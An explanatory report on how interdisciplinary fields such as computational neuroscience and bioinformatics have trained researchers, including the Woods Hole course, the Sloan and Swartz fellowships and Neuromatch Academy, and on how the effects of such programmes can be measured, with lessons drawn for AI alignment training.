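# How new interdisciplinary fields recruit and train researchers, and what AI alignment can learn from them

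## What do research training programmes do, and how can their effect be measured?

A research training programme brings people into a field of research and prepares them to work in it. In an established discipline, the usual route is the doctorate. A chemistry student, for example, takes a first degree, joins a chemistry department, works for some years under a supervisor and leaves with a qualification that other chemists recognise. A new field that draws on several disciplines begins without most of this. At a university with separate biology and mathematics departments, a student who wants to model the brain mathematically has to enrol in one of them and will learn perhaps half of what the work needs. The people who could teach the other half work in the other department and publish in different journals.

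Cancer prevention research draws on epidemiologists, biologists, behavioural scientists and nutritionists. Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention*, noted that it has no organisations that issue a recognised qualification and that people define the field in different ways. Employers in such a field cannot infer much from an applicant's degree. The field's members are also hard to count, which makes it harder to tell whether training has increased their number.

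People who build new fields have mostly turned to five formats:

- A summer school is an intensive taught course of days or weeks, usually residential, with lectures and projects.
- A fellowship is a paid, selective period of research under a supervisor, lasting from about ten weeks to several years.
- A training grant is money that a funder gives to a university or similar body to run training, so that the institution chooses the trainees.
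- An open course, usually online, admits large numbers or anyone who signs up.
- A supervised project puts a beginner or a small team to work on one piece of research with an experienced researcher, often part-time.

Real programmes mix these. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* (Jacob, Gacad and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a programme for cancer researchers in implementation research, a young field that studies how to get medical findings into everyday practice. Its fellows attended two five-day summer institutes, had a mentor for two years, and could join quarterly webinars and a yearly gathering at the field's main conference. The US National Cancer Institute's own fellowship is much more intensive. It takes 10 to 15 people a year, supports them for up to four years, and pays for a master's degree in public health alongside the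 research.

AI alignment, research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is in a similar position. It draws on machine learning, mathematics, computer security and philosophy, and few universities teach it as a separate subject. A computer science degree covers how to train a model but seldom how to check what goals the model has learned. Newcomers therefore often enter the field through short courses, supervised projects and fellowships. Non-profit organisations run many of these under the name "AI safety". Funders and applicants want to know whether the programmes work, but finding out is hard for the same reasons as in other new fields.

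### Four things a programme may do

A programme can help a field in four ways, which are easy to confuse because a successful graduate looks much the same in each.

A training programme may attract people who would not otherwise have entered the field. If so, many participants should be new to the subject, and the field should start to gain people from backgrounds it did not draw on before. An evaluator who compares participants with rejected applicants will miss most of this effect, because the rejected applicants had also heard of the field and applied.

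A training programme may teach people to do better research. If it does, participants should do better work than similar people who did not take part, and a judge who does not know who attended should be able to see the difference. Jacob and colleagues report that their fellows' research competencies had risen 6 and 18 months after the first training. This is consistent with the programme having taught them, but early-career researchers also learn a good deal in 18 months on their own.

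A training programme may certify people to employers. A selective programme picks out strong applicants, and an employer may hire a graduate simply because they trust that selection. If so, graduates should get a first job sooner or get a better one, without any improvement in their work, and this advantage should shrink once employers can read the graduates' writing. This could happen even if participants learned nothing, and it would still save employers some effort in searching.

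Finally, a programme may connect people to supervisors and colleagues. Evidence of this would be joint papers with people the participant met there, and jobs found through them. At the summer institutes that Jacob and colleagues describe, fellows with overlapping interests organised manuscripts together, so some of the papers that followed may have resulted more from meeting other fellows than from the lectures.

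The practical implications depend on which of these produces a programme's benefit. If it is teaching, lectures can go online and reach thousands of people at little extra cost. If it is certification, an examination might do the job more cheaply than a fellowship. If it is connecting people, the programme can grow only as fast as it finds willing supervisors.

### What counts as a productive researcher

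Evaluators have used several measures of success, each with a weakness.

| Measure | What evaluators count | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the field | Former participants who work in it at a set date | The figure moves with the definition of the field |
| Papers | Publications, sometimes only those on the field's subject | Disciplines publish at very different rates |
| Citations | References to those papers in later ones | They take years to build up and favour crowded topics |
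| Grants | Awards or money won | One early award makes later ones more likely |
| Posts | Jobs held, such as a tenured professorship | Someone equally good might have filled the post |
| Organisations founded | New laboratories, companies or non-profits | They are rare, so one founder can decide the result |

How a study defines staying in the field can greatly affect its results. Faupel-Badger and colleagues asked former fellows and rejected finalists how much of their current work concerned cancer prevention. Among the fellows, 52.1% spent most of their time on it, compared with 15.3% of the finalists, a ratio of more than three to one. Counting everyone who does any such work changes the figures to about 88% and 55%.

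Results can also depend on whether a study counts papers or citations. *Strengthening the clinical academic pathway*, a systematic review of schemes for doctors and dentists who do research, found 14 studies that counted publications, nine of which reported a significant increase. Three of the five studies that looked at first-author papers found a gain, as did two of the four that looked at measures of impact, such as the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each).

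Grant funding is an imperfect measure of a training programme's effect because it partly reflects who won grants before. Williams, in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, reported on applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for an early-career award. Over the next eight years, those just below won half as much grant money as those just above. The gap did not depend on scientific accomplishments, and it arose partly because those who missed the award applied less often.

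An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the programme look good. *Developing Population Health Scientists* (Realmuto, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared former scholars of an American population health programme with a control group. The scholars did better on scholarly productivity and engagement with the field, but the two groups were similar on the other outcomes. Reporting only the outcomes on which the scholars did better would make the programme look more effective than the full results do.

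### What each study design can show

A placement rate, the share of former participants who work in the field at a stated time, is weak evidence of a programme's effect by itself. The effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people, and to the field, without the programme. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators look for a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. The main danger is a selection effect, a difference that arises because the programme selected or attracted people who would have done well anyway.

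The British government guidance *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* ranks study designs by how confidently an evaluator can attribute a change to the policy. Random assignment ranks highest, followed by well-matched comparisons and designs that use a cut-off score, then comparisons with unmatched groups, and finally studies with no comparison group. For training programmes, the order from weakest to strongest is surveys of participants alone, comparisons with people who declined a place, comparisons with rejected finalists, comparisons with applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, and random assignment. The main alignment programmes have so far published only results without a comparison group.

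Participant surveys are good for finding out where people work and what they thought of the teaching, but much less good for finding out what would have happened without the programme. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compared participants' ratings of three American employment and welfare programmes, all tested by random assignment, with estimates of the programmes' effects. It found essentially no relationship in two programmes and a modest positive one in the third, perhaps because the survey question was worded differently. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2020), suggests a reason. Ratings were correlated with how much help people had received and how well they were doing afterwards, neither of which is the effect of the programme.

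*Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2016) found something similar among entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. Winners overestimated how much the prize had improved their chances of running a firm and how much it had helped the firm grow. Researchers, including doctoral students, may have a better idea of their alternatives than job seekers and entrepreneurs do, but it would take some evidence to show this.

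People who declined a place are an attractive comparison group because they passed the same selection as those who accepted. But their reasons for declining can bias the result. Those who took a job in the field instead will make the programme look less effective than it is, while those who had lost interest in the subject will make it look more effective, and evaluators seldom know how many of each there are. *QPIE* cites comparing volunteers with people who did not take up the same offer as an example of a weak design. Faupel-Badger and colleagues left people who had declined a place out of their comparison group.

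Rejected finalists are a useful comparison group because they wanted the place and came close to getting it. Faupel-Badger and colleagues compared 119 former fellows with 85 people whom the programme had interviewed and turned down, all of whom had completed postdoctoral training somewhere. After adjustment for age, discipline, employer and other differences, the fellows' odds of working mainly in cancer prevention were about five times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 13, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Among those sent the survey, 59% of fellows and 43% of rejected finalists answered it, and people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

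Jacob and colleagues avoided that last difficulty by using public records of papers and grants, which didn't require anyone to respond. They compared 55 fellows with all 47 rejected applicants, a group less closely matched to the fellows than finalists would be, and the selection effect is clear in their data. Fellows had 3.8 times the odds of publishing in the field after applying, but 36.4% of them had already published in it before then, compared with 14.9% of rejected applicants, an odds ratio of about 3.3. Adjusting for earlier publications and career length reduced the later ratio from 3.8 to 2.9. This adjustment removes only the differences included in the model. The faculty had also chosen fellows for their commitment to the field, and committed people may publish with or without a summer institute.

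A near-miss design narrows the comparison to applicants just above and just below the admission line. The reasoning, as *Guidance and resources for evaluating policy in government* puts it for policies in general, is that people who fall just outside a cut-off are often very similar to those who just qualify. The formal version is called regression discontinuity. The evaluator plots each applicant's later outcome against the application score and fits a line on either side of the cut-off. Ability should rise smoothly with the score, while admission jumps at one point, so a jump in outcomes at the same point is the estimate:

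effect at the line = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

Suppose the share of applicants who end up in the field rises gradually with their score, reaching 55% just below the cut-off, and is 65% just above it. The estimated effect is then 10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the panel kept to the scores and did not move favoured candidates above the cut-off. It also applies only to people near the cut-off, so it doesn't show the effect on the two or three best participants, from whom a programme may expect most of its value. The design also needs many applicants close to the cut-off, which a fellowship with a dozen places may not have. Finally, rejection can discourage people, as it did the grant applicants in Williams's report, so part of the gap may reflect harm to rejected applicants rather than a benefit to those admitted.

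Random assignment removes the selection effect because chance decides who gets in. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) studied a mentoring workshop for women in junior economics posts. The workshop's organisers randomly assigned applicants to attend or to serve as controls. After five years, the women in the 2004 group who attended had on average 0.4 more major federal grants and 3 more publications than the controls, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have a paper in a top-tier journal. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) later found that attendees were also more likely than controls to have stayed in academia and to have won tenure at a highly ranked institution.

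*QPIE* says the usual objection to allocating places by lot, that it is unfair, is easy to answer when nobody knows whether the scheme works or when there are more applicants than places. It suggests a random waiting list as one option. The wait for results is a harder problem, since the tenure results appeared 16 years after the first workshop. A trial also measures the effect of the whole programme on people who applied, so a trial alone cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of certification or a good contact.

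### From placements to people added

Even a well-run trial can give a misleading picture of a programme's effect on the field as a whole, because participants and controls may be competing for the same jobs. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets in France. They randomly set the share of job seekers in each market who would get help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly chose the individuals. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job, but the gains faded and came partly at the expense of job seekers who didn't get help, leaving very little net benefit. A trial that randomised only individuals would have overstated the benefit, because its controls would have included some of the people who lost out.

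When a training programme places someone in a job that an equally good person would have filled anyway, the placement adds nobody to the field. Economists call this displacement. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses the word for gains in one area that come with losses in nearby areas.

An invented example puts selection and displacement together. A programme trains 100 people and 80 of them go on to work in the field, so it advertises a placement rate of 80%. Suppose 70 would have got there anyway. The programme has then added at most 10. Suppose also that half of those 10 took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled. The field gains 5:

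(80 − 70) × (1 − 0.5) = 5

If the programme cost $1 million, it spent $12,500 for each placement and $200,000 for each person added. It might still be good value at $200,000 per person, and that figure leaves out any benefit to the 70 who would have got there anyway, some of whom may have arrived a year sooner or do better work because of the training. But the result depends heavily on how many people would have got there anyway, which nobody observes. If that number is 75 instead of 70, the gain falls by half, from 5 people to 2.5. A good comparison group can provide an estimate of it. Employers have to supply the share of jobs that others would have filled, because they know whom else they would have hired.

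## How did computational neuroscience recruit and train its researchers?

Computational neuroscience uses mathematics and computer models to work out how nerve cells process information, alone and in networks. Researchers need to know what real nerve cells do and how to write equations for them, and in the early 1990s few people knew both. Paul Miller directs a centre at Brandeis University for theoretical neuroscience, which is much the same field. He recalls in The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support* that only a handful of places worked on the subject then. He says that probably every major research university now has a professor with the skills.

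Three training programmes were part of that growth. The Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, started a four-week summer course in 1988. The Sloan and Swartz foundations funded fellowships from 1994 to 2025. Neuromatch Academy has taught large online classes since 2020. Their published results are head counts, ratings and the names of successful alumni, with no comparison group. Any judgement of their effect must therefore rest largely on how each programme worked and whether its participants had another way into the field.

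### The Woods Hole summer course

James Bower and Christof Koch of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) founded the Woods Hole course, Methods in Computational Neuroscience, and directed it for its first five years. *Training in Methods in Computational Neuroscience* (Bower and Koch, 1992) describes the fifth year in detail.

The laboratory sent notices to several thousand departments and individuals, advertised in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, and wrote to many institutions that served minority students. Only 37 people applied. The course offered places to 23, and all accepted. The small response to such wide advertising suggests that few people yet wanted to enter the field. Some may also have balked at the fee, which was $1,500 including room and board the following year, or at leaving their own laboratories for a month.

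The class was mostly graduate students, with two postdoctoral researchers, two faculty members and one undergraduate. Fifteen of the 23 came from neuroscience, physiology, medicine and other life or cognitive sciences, six from engineering, mathematics or physics, and two from biophysics. Only one belonged to a department of computational neuroscience. The course therefore mainly taught modelling to life and cognitive scientists, and taught biology to a smaller group who already knew the mathematics. Ten students came from outside the United States. Seven were women, which Bower and Koch called quite unusual for a theoretical field.

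On a typical day the students heard two lectures, took a tutorial and worked in the computer laboratory, where at least one of the five teaching assistants was on duty from noon to midnight. The lectures began with the single nerve cell, including the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how currents through the cell's membrane produce an electrical pulse. Later lectures covered small networks that generate rhythmic movements, then vision and the cortex. The tutorials filled gaps in the students' mathematics, in subjects such as linear algebra, probability and information theory, and one introduced the Unix operating system. Every student had a networked workstation. Sun Microsystems had supplied hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of these machines, and few students could have used them so freely at home.

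The directors changed the course in response to complaints. Students in earlier years had objected that some lecturers talked mostly about their own research, so Bower and Koch gradually settled on a core group who taught general methods. Contact between students and faculty had also tended to drop sharply in the final week, when the faculty went to a concurrent workshop run by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. In 1992 the two directors mostly stayed away from the workshop, and contact did not drop as it had before. Other requests mattered less. Many students had asked for a second simulation program, NEURON, but only two used it for their projects, and only one student stayed for an optional fifth week.

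The students' project reports, which the directors printed almost unedited, show that most of the class left the four-week course with simulation software they could use and a partly built model, and that very few finished a piece of research. Adelle Coster, an electrical engineering student from Australia, made only minor changes to an existing tutorial simulation, but wrote that she now probably knew enough to get a start. Jill Nicolaus, a biology student from Chicago, did little more than rebuild a model she already had in other software, because she decided that the lectures were a better use of the month. Yifat Prut and Eyal Seidemann, from two universities in Israel, built a detailed model of one cell together and ran it several times. Emilio Salinas, a biophysics student from Mexico, could not make the simulator handle one of the currents in a lobster nerve cell, so he and a teaching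 assistant altered its source code to allow a more general kind of current. Another student's report mentions the new component. Mark Tommerdahl, a physiologist on the faculty of the University of North Carolina, planned to start his own course with the same software.

At least three of the 23 members of the class became professors who study the brain. Salinas runs a laboratory at Wake Forest University School of Medicine that studies how single neurons contribute to decisions under time pressure. Seidemann is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he lists computational neuroscience among his interests. Winrich Freiwald, then a biology student at Tübingen, now heads a laboratory at Rockefeller University. He shared a Kavli Prize, one of the main awards in neuroscience, for discovering the brain system that recognises faces, as Rockefeller University's *Winrich Freiwald wins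 the 2024 Kavli Prize for Neuroscience* (2024) explains. Calculating a placement rate would require knowing what careers the other 20 had.

Freiwald's case also shows how hard it is to attribute a career to a course. *In search of ourselves* (Freiwald, 2024) recounts that he had decided on neuroscience by the time he left school and attended his first conference on it in 1988. He later moved to Tübingen partly because of his interest in computational neuroscience. In his account of his student years, he credits schoolteachers, lecturers and conference talks, and does not mention Woods Hole. At the course there, he modelled rhythmic activity in the cortex, and for his doctorate he joined a group that was testing whether cells firing in synchrony represent objects. The month-long course may well have helped him with that question, but it was not what brought him into the field.

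Bower and Koch handed the course over after five years. A search committee under Sejnowski chose two physicists from Bell Laboratories, David Tank and David Kleinfeld, and later directors have also served for about five years each. The Fairhall Lab, whose head was then finishing her term as co-director, marked the course's 25th summer in 2012 with a post listing the five pairs who had run it by then. Regular handovers kept the course from depending on its founders and brought in directors with different scientific interests. Mark Goldman, one of the directors who took over in 2013, had been a student on the course in 1997. The post includes a photograph of his class and identifies five members who later became faculty, including Karl Deisseroth and Mark Schnitzer of Stanford. This is evidence that the course attracted strong people, though they might have had much the same careers without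 it.

The format has barely changed. The 2026 course had 24 places and ran for four weeks, with the last week reserved for projects, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Methods in Computational Neuroscience*. Applicants need a strong background in one discipline and must have made some effort to learn a second. Theorists and experimentalists who have worked on the same problem now give the core lectures together, and students from the two sides often do the exercises in mixed teams. At 24 places a summer, the course would have taught fewer than 1,000 people since 1988.

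The summer course also costs a lot per student. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it $169,736, according to the grant database Grantome, or about $7,100 for each of 24 places, and other funders and the students paid too. According to the application, no single university could assemble the same visiting faculty. The yearly award had risen to $213,596 by 2020, according to NIH RePORTER's *Training in Methods of Computational Neuroscience (MCN)*. The 2020 summary describes lasting contacts and career advances as expected benefits for students, but neither year's summary gives figures on what earlier students had gone on to do. Grantome links six papers to the grant, three of them about teaching neuroscience. These are too few to represent the work of several hundred alumni, who have little reason to acknowledge a summer course in a paper years later.

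### The Sloan and Swartz fellowships

A four-week course could introduce a physicist to neuroscience but was too short to train a neuroscientist. Charles Stevens of the Salk Institute in California, who lectured on the 1992 course, wanted a much longer program that would recruit people trained in mathematics, physics, engineering or computer science and place them in laboratories that did experiments on the brain.

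J. Anthony Movshon of New York University explained the thinking behind this to The Transmitter. In a mature science, theorists tell experimentalists what to measure, but neuroscience had many experimentalists and few theorists, so the experimentalists told the theorists what to model. Stevens took his proposal to Hirsch Cohen, a grant officer at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds science and engineering.

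In 1994 the foundation set up centres for theoretical neuroscience at the Salk Institute, Brandeis, Caltech, New York University and the University of California, San Francisco. It divided $7 million among the five centres over three years, an average of about $470,000 a year each, and renewed the grants in 1997 for three more years. Most of the money paid for postdoctoral researchers from the physical sciences, though some centres used part of it to hire faculty.

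Sloan usually starts projects and leaves others to continue them. Cohen found a successor in Jerome Swartz, the engineer behind the handheld barcode scanner, whose foundation agreed to take over the programme in the early 2000s. The Swartz Foundation added six centres, starting with the University of California, San Diego, in 2002 and later including Columbia, Yale and Harvard. It also paid for individual fellows elsewhere. Over three decades the programme supported more than 100 postdoctoral fellows at more than a dozen institutions, which is only three or four new fellows a year unless the total was well above 100.

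The fellowships gave newcomers to neuroscience time to learn the field, which an ordinary research grant could not easily do. As Miller points out, laboratory heads who pay a postdoctoral researcher from their main grant need someone who will produce results straight away. A physicist who has never seen an experiment on a living brain will not do that, and may need a long time to learn which biological details a model has to account for. Hiring such a person from a grant risks money that the laboratory needs for its own experiments. The laboratory head risks much less when a foundation pays the salary. Fellows could also work on abstract questions that no particular experiment required.

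Ann Kennedy, now at the Scripps Research Institute, says her fellowship helped her get a place in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech because he could try out the arrangement without spending his own funds. Her account is more useful than general praise because it identifies a decision that the money may have changed. But Anderson might have hired her anyway, and her account is still one person's estimate of what would otherwise have happened, the kind of estimate that McKenzie's prize winners got wrong.

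The programme also brought theorists together. Each centre gave its institution several theorists at once, and the fellows and faculty of all the centres met every year to debate current work. Xiao-Jing Wang of New York University remembers those discussions as important for the field. Eve Marder, the founding director of the Brandeis centre, says that opening the fellowships to people from any country made the field international. Both claims are plausible, but they come from people whose institutions the programme funded. Miller trained at the Brandeis centre before he became its director.

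The best public record of what happened to the trainees is Brandeis University's *Distinguished Alumni of the Swartz Center at Brandeis*, which lists 31 former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. It introduces them as holders of faculty positions, though one is an engineer at the technology company Qualcomm and another manages data analytics at Johns Hopkins University. Most are professors or lead research groups, which is an impressive result for one centre. But the list does not give the total number of trainees, and 31 people would be 78% of 40 trainees but only 31% of 100. Even the higher figure would not show that the training made a difference without a comparison with similar physicists and mathematicians who wanted to enter neuroscience but did not win a place.

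In 2024 the Brain Prize went to Larry Abbott, Sejnowski and Haim Sompolinsky, who directed the Swartz Foundation's centres at Columbia, the Salk Institute and Harvard (Swartz Foundation, 2024). Sejnowski and Sompolinsky were already teaching or planning to teach at Woods Hole in the early 1990s, before the centres existed. The award suggests that the foundation backed leading scientists, who may have been good people to learn from, but it is not evidence about the programme's fellows.

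The background of fellowship holders seems to have changed over the years. The University of Washington's *Former Swartz Postdoctoral Fellows* describes the doctorates of six recent fellows. One was in applied mathematics, but at least four of the six fellows had already studied the brain or neural networks for their doctorates, in places such as the Weizmann Institute's theoretical neuroscience programme and Sejnowski's laboratory. Several had begun in physics or control theory but had changed fields before the fellowship. By this stage a fellowship was less likely to bring a newcomer into the field than to keep a trained theorist in it for a few more years. The sample is small and from a single university, but one would expect this change once a field has its own doctoral programmes.

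The programme closed in 2025. The foundation cited "financial constraints" in an email to a grantee, The Transmitter reported. Its tax filings show that its income had been negative every year since 2012 and that its assets had steadily fallen. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory regretted the timing, since American science was also losing public funding, but thought the programme had largely done its job. He now rarely hears the complaint, which he often heard in the 1990s, that theorists know nothing about the data.

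Others have taken up the same idea. In October 2025, Shea-Brown announced a new round of three-year fellowships for people from technical backgrounds who want to work on the brain (*Shanahan Fellowship at Allen Institute / UW*, 2025). Each fellow has one mentor at the Allen Institute in Seattle and one at the University of Washington, and salaries start at $106,780. Koch, who founded the Woods Hole course, directs the fellowship with Adrienne Fairhall, a former co-director of the course.

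### Neuromatch Academy

The Woods Hole course and the fellowships took a few people at a time and placed them among senior scientists. Neuromatch Academy, which began in 2020, aimed instead to admit nearly everyone who could keep up. The pandemic had cancelled that year's summer schools, and a group of researchers around Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania built an online replacement in under three months. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Self-Organized Movement to Create an Inclusive Computational Neuroscience School*, about 200 volunteers worked 16,000 hours, or roughly nine hours per student. The school accepted 80 to 90% of applicants.

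Neuromatch Academy taught 1,757 students over three weeks in July. Its organisers, van Viegen, Akrami and colleagues, describe in *Neuromatch Academy* how they kept students in so large a class actively taking part. They divided the students into 185 groups, most often of nine people, and matched them by time zone, language and interests. One of 191 paid teaching assistants led each group. Each day began with a short recorded lecture on the main question. The groups then worked through exercises in a web browser, where students never had to write more than a few lines of code and could move sliders to see how a model's behaviour changed. A second lecture extended the ideas, and a live session with experts ended the day. Students also worked in teams of three to five on a project that used real data or addressed a theoretical question, with 277 volunteer researchers as mentors.

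The base fee was $100, which the organisers adjusted to wages in each student's country, and about 15% of students paid nothing. Groups worked in more than a dozen languages. About half of the students were women, against 17 or 18% of participants at Cosyne, a leading conference in the field. Salman Maqbool, a participant from Pakistan, told the Simons Foundation that costs and visas made attending a summer school in person almost impossible. About 50 students in Iran could attend only because the US government granted an exemption from sanctions three hours before the school opened. Without Neuromatch, people like these would probably not have attended a summer school at all. This is good evidence that the academy widened access to training, but it doesn't show how many of the students became researchers.

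Van Viegen and colleagues report a retention rate of 86.7%, compared with 5 to 10% for large open online courses. They counted students as retained if they attended more than half of the classes, which is a fairly easy standard. The comparison is also uneven, because open courses count everyone who signs up, whereas Neuromatch had screened its students, usually charged them and given them a group that expected them each morning. The rate also excludes about 5,000 people who registered as observers and could use the materials at their own pace. If none of the observers completed half of the course, the rate for everyone who registered would be about 23%. The small groups probably contributed to the high rate among enrolled students, who rated their fellow group members and teaching assistants among the most useful parts of the school. But no students took the same course without a group, so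 the size of that contribution is unknown.

In the final survey, which more than 90% of students completed, 94% of respondents said they would recommend the school. With so many responses, the result is unlikely to reflect only a few enthusiasts. It is good evidence that students enjoyed the course and found it useful, but weak evidence about their later research. The online social events were less successful, as fewer students came and the faculty rarely did. This matters if much of a summer school's value lies in meeting future supervisors.

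Neuromatch has since added courses in deep learning, in the overlap between AI and neuroscience, and in climate science. By the end of 2025 it had taught 13,217 students from 137 countries. About 55% came from low- and middle-income countries, according to Neuromatch's *Mission & Strategy*, which also acknowledges that enrolment has fallen steadily for five years. Neuromatch's monthly update *August 2025* (2025) reports 2,102 students in 2024 and 1,592 in 2025. *July 2026* (2026) reports 1,257 students across the latest summer's four courses, fewer than took the single course offered in the first summer.

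Personal attention has fallen faster than enrolment. Neuromatch had one teaching assistant for every nine students in 2020 and one for every 11 or 12 in 2026. The number of project mentors fell from 277 in the first year to 131 in 2025, and Neuromatch reminded volunteers in *March 2026* (2026) that there would be none in 2026. It also has evidence that the quality of teaching assistants varies between groups. A school that gives each student a teaching assistant and a mentor has to find more of both as it grows, and Neuromatch relies heavily on volunteers.

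Neuromatch is nevertheless cheap. In 2025 students paid an average of $188 in tuition, and the academy spent about $93 per student on teaching assistants. The scientists who design the courses and give the lectures mostly donate their time, so the true cost is higher than the accounts suggest. Even so, it is far cheaper than Woods Hole, where one grant alone came to $7,100 per place. Neuromatch could have a much smaller effect on each student and still do more for the field per dollar, but nobody has measured either effect.

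In March 2026 the organisation published its 2025 Impact Report. The headline figures on the report's web page, Neuromatch's *Our Impact*, are mostly counts of students, countries, teaching assistants, volunteers (2,500) and micropublications (35 short, citable research reports), presented alongside participants' stories. According to the strategy document, 82% of participants rate the academy as excellent and 76% say it directly advanced their careers or professional goals. These figures describe the academy's reach and popularity. The 76% comes closest to measuring an effect, but it relies on participants judging what would have happened without the academy, and the job seekers studied by Smith and colleagues were poor at this kind of judgement.

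Neuromatch says it plans to track its alumni over time through surveys and ORCID, a system of identification numbers that links researchers to their publications. As of August 2026, this was still largely a plan. Neuromatch's *August 2026* (2026) reports that the organization was preparing to apply for a grant of up to $50,000, partly to improve this tracking. Many students now take deep learning or climate science, so an evaluator would also first have to decide which fields count as success.

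### How much of the field's growth came from training?

The programmes shared trainees and teachers. Salinas attended Woods Hole in 1992 and later trained at the Brandeis centre. Goldman attended Woods Hole in 1997, also trained at Brandeis, and then returned to direct the Woods Hole course. If both programmes count Goldman as a success, one researcher is counted twice, and we can't tell from either count which programme made the difference, or whether either did. Marder lectured at Woods Hole in 1992, two years before Sloan money reached Brandeis, and Sejnowski lectured there and later directed the Salk centre. The overlap suggests that the programmes connected people, but it makes their separate effects nearly impossible to distinguish after the fact.

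Neuroscience also had growing reasons to hire theorists. New methods of recording and imaging produced far more data, and the Fairhall Lab wrote in 2012 that these methods were posing deep new problems for theory. Computers also became cheap. In 1992 a student needed a workstation on loan from a manufacturer, but by 2020 a web browser was enough. Departments with so much data would probably have looked for people with mathematical training even if Stevens had never approached the Sloan Foundation.

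They would still have needed to find such people somewhere, however, and here the early fellowships are the most likely to have made a difference. The fellowships started when few institutions trained theorists, and they removed one obstacle, which was that laboratory heads were reluctant to pay for someone who still had to learn biology. They probably brought in some physicists who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and brought others in sooner, though nobody knows how many. The case for Woods Hole is that it taught and connected people who, like Freiwald, were mostly already entering the field.

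Evaluators could get better evidence at little expense by comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones. Woods Hole turned away 14 applicants in 1992, too few for a useful comparison, but there would be enough if an evaluator could combine many years of admissions records. Neuromatch's *Impact Scholars Program* offers a newer opportunity. In this six-month, part-time program, small teams continue a research project under a supervisor. For the 2025–26 round, 76 groups applied and 20 got in, according to Neuromatch's *November 2025* (2025). The 56 rejected groups had also formed teams and proposed projects. An evaluator could follow both sets of groups through public records of their papers, as Jacob and colleagues did with cancer researchers, and use the reviewers' scores to compare groups that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed.

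## How did bioinformatics train people to work in both biology and computing?

Bioinformatics uses computing and statistics to store and analyse biological data such as DNA sequences. It had existed on a small scale since at least the 1970s, but it grew quickly once the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole of human DNA, began in 1990. Laboratories began to produce far more data than biologists could analyse without programming, which few of them had learned. *Hidden in the Middle* (Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson, 2016) quotes a 1998 warning from the project's leaders that demand for people who could work between biology and fields such as computer science greatly exceeded the supply.

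Bioinformatics employers already wanted more people than they could find, so trainees probably displaced few other candidates. But self-taught people could also find work in that market, so a trainee who got a job might well have got one without the training. In computational neuroscience, by contrast, fellowship programs often had to persuade laboratory heads to take on a theorist at all.

Working biologists mostly needed enough computing to handle their own data, which a short course could begin to teach. Inventing new methods of analysis required much deeper knowledge of both subjects. The US government paid for several years of training through grants to universities, which also created new degrees. The genome project also prompted the field's first specialist journals, conferences and departments, as Bartlett, Lewis and Williams explain in *Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics*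 (2016).

### The National Library of Medicine's training grants

The US National Library of Medicine paid for training in medicine and computing well before the genome project. *Don Lindberg's influence on future generations*, a history of its programmes, shows how its aims changed. In 1976 the library thought only a few unusual people could master two disciplines well enough to lead in either. So it offered medical teachers one or two years of guided study, so they could see where a computer would help and explain their needs to a specialist.

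In 1984 the National Library of Medicine began to train researchers. It gave grants to five universities, which started with 21 trainees, mostly postdoctoral researchers. The round of awards that began in 2002 supported 18 programmes and, by its end, more than 270 trainees a year. The library cut its grants in 2011, and in 2017 it supported 210 trainees at 14 universities. It has since announced nearly $58 million over five years for 18 institutions, an average of about $640,000 a year each.

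The early programmes concentrated on clinical uses of computing. At the 1990 meeting of trainees and faculty, Donald Lindberg, the library's director from 1984 to 2015, urged everyone to consider moving into bioinformatics. Many of them had not known that the library was taking up the field. When large amounts of genome data became available, the library could broaden programmes that already had staff and students.

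The grants paid for up to five years of doctoral study, and for a time the library topped up the stipends of people with computer science training to draw them into the field. At the annual meetings, trainees from different universities presented their work and got to know one another. The early meetings included a cookout at Lindberg's house. After more universities began offering degrees in the subject, the library required trainees to earn one, either a doctorate or, for postdoctoral researchers, a master's.

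Current trainees often have supervisors from more than one discipline or institution. According to Gulf Coast Consortia's *NLM Training Program in Biomedical Informatics and Data Science* (2026), Isha Chakraborty, a doctoral student at Rice University, is using computer vision to analyse movement for medical assessments. She has one mentor at Rice and two at Baylor College of Medicine.

The library also sponsored a study of what happened to its trainees, 507 of whom finished between 1996 and 2005. It found that 40% had careers in academia, 18% in business and 17% in healthcare organisations, while 10% were still training and 1% worked for the government. The history, which is a tribute to Lindberg, does not account for the other 14%. By 2006, 51% of trainees had written or co-written at least one article, conference paper, abstract or book. Some had only just finished, and people in hospitals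 and companies have less reason to publish, but 51% is still modest for a scheme meant to produce researchers.

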